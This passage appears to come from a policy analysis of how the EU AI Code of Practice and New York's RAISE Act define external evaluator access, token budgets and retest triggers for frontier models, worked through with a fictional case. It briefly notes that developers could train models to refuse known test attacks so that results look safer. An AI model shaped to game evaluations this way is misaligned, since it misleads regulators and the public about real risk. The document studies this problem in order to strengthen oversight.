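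"Materially" is undefined, so whether the July result counts as a material change depends on what it is compared with. The success rate rose by 25 points, more than doubling, and used up five-sixths of the margin, but it stayed below the limit. Comparing the score with the margin fits the Code better, because the company's justification has to include the margin. A lawyer who wants to avoid an update will compare it with the limit instead.

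Risk estimates can make the problem worse because Measure 3.4 lets a Signatory express them in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A company that rated the risk "moderate" in March could say in July that it is still moderate and that nothing material has changed. The tiers must be measurable, so the AI Office should ask for the scores behind the label.

### An attempt to give the terms content

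Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to define what external evaluators should get under the Code. They combine time, access to the model and information about it into three levels, each corresponding to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information about tools and settings | Time | Standard in the Code |
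|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters that evaluators can switch off | The system prompt and the model's affordances | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, and the probabilities it assigns to them | Also how tools connect to the model, and its settings when it runs | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
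| 3 | Also the model's internal calculations, and full access to its filters | Also the design of the agent's scaffold | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The levels would help in the March dispute. At level 1, an evaluator would know that the model had a command line. At level 2, the evaluator could also see the model's runtime settings and fine-tune the model to find abilities that prompting had not revealed. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because existing technical and legal safeguards can address most of the security risks.

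They suggest level 1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and level 3 for even larger jumps or when a release decision depends on the results. This works for a company that already knows roughly how much a model has improved. It is less useful for the May browser, because the evaluators would be testing to find that out. A company that called the browser a minor update could choose level 1, the level least likely to show that the description was wrong.

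The levels also don't fully match the Code's definitions. Charnock and colleagues list 20 business days as best practice, but they report that the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Leading providers can hardly accept a period as best practice if they don't offer it. Several of the paper's examples for the state of the art, such as fine-tuning and word probabilities, are forms of access that companies had already offered by 2023. The levels are more convincing as a proposal for what the Code should require than as an interpretation of its definitions.

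A Signatory could also question whether the three standards apply to external access at all, because the Code's main word for evaluators' access, time and budgets is "adequate", which the glossary doesn't define. The Code uses "appropriate" only for some of the details, such as access to the model's internal calculations.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information about companies' practices, that people may disagree about the Code, and that the levels will need to change. Reaching a level wouldn't guarantee compliance. The levels don't include a token budget or a number of attempts, so the lawyers in the March dispute would still have to argue about the 5 million tokens.

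### Should the wording be more exact?

The Code's drafters defend open wording mainly because the technology changes quickly. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and want Signatories to interpret the chapter by its purpose, so that it remains "future-proof". The case supports them, because if the Code had fixed the budget at 5 million tokens in 2025, the March test would have fully complied and the AI Office would have had no argument for a larger budget.

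Another of the drafters' reasons is proportionality. Recital (c) says the scrutiny of a model, including the detail in its documentation, should match the risk. A rule requiring 50 million tokens per task would waste money on a model that can't complete the first step of an attack. NIST similarly notes that its own recommended practices may not suit every context and that others may work as well.

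SIIA asked NIST to label some practices "aspirational", arguing that existing methods for measuring misuse risk are limited. The label fits some advice, such as how to size a safety margin, but it is much less convincing for a token budget, which any evaluator can set and record.

Fixed tests also encourage developers to train their models for those specific tests. If companies knew that regulators would use the same 40 attacks, they could train their models to refuse those attacks but not similar ones. The Code partly guards against this by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The risk comes from fixing the tasks, so a rule that set a minimum number of attempts or required a command line would be much harder to game.

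The main argument against open wording is that companies put unequal effort into testing. Suppose a competitor tests an equally capable model with 50 million tokens and reports a success rate of 45%. The developer in the case tested less and reports 20%, so its model looks safer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model's ability omits how testers elicited it, the claim is really about "a testing configuration". It cites work by METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on some agent tasks than differences between model versions.

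Both state legislatures called for standardised disclosure but left the test conditions to the developers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely, in that regulators use evaluations to control releases and to decide what happens when a model changes, but leave the technical detail to industry practice. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", without identifying any.

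In the memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul also objected that the original RAISE Act wasn't specific enough. So a developer facing a large fine and a critic who wants stricter tests can both prefer a number to the word "appropriate", although they would choose different numbers.

Open wording also depends on a regulator having staff who can argue about what it requires. To challenge the March test, the AI Office would need people who could explain why 5 million tokens was too few and repeat the test if the company disagreed. New York is only now hiring for its AI oversight office. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September 2026. Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would go much further than a rule on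 test conditions.

The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The oversight office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by 1 January 2027. In the fictional case, the office would have had less than three months of experience with the law when the model came out. It could easily check whether the company had registered, but would need much more expertise to judge whether the framework described the tests in enough detail.

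Open wording is easiest to justify for the choice of tasks and techniques, which change quickly, and harder to justify for retest triggers. A rule requiring a light test whenever a developer connected a new kind of tool would have covered the browser added in May, and nobody would have had to decide first whether the change was material. Companies would run some unnecessary tests, but the rule wouldn't go out of date when a better scaffold appeared.

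### Standards that could settle the terms

Article 55(2) of the AI Act provides for *harmonised standards*, European technical standards written at the Commission's request. A provider that followed one would be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is more than the Code offers. A harmonised standard for testing general-purpose models could define a minimum budget or specify which changes require a new test. Under the Code, Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions.

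AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should have "sufficient technical access" to assess the features they are testing. It recommends giving them the system prompt, the company's own test results and information about known weaknesses, and letting them fine-tune a model if its users can. This would help an outside team in March. But "sufficient" is as vague as "adequate", and Charnock and colleagues find that neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

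NIST's drafts on benchmarks, AI evaluation in general and uplift could provide common methods for recording a configuration. They are voluntary, but the frameworks that state law requires must address national standards. If a final NIST document recommended reporting the token budget with every score, the company in the case would have to explain how it dealt with that advice.

The AI Office could explain "materially" sooner than a standards body could, and without a new Code, because Recital (i) requires Signatories to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. For example, the Office could treat the loss of half a safety margin as material.

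California's Department of Technology doesn't have to consider "substantially modified" in its yearly review of definitions, so the developer in the case would probably still be using its own definition in September 2027.
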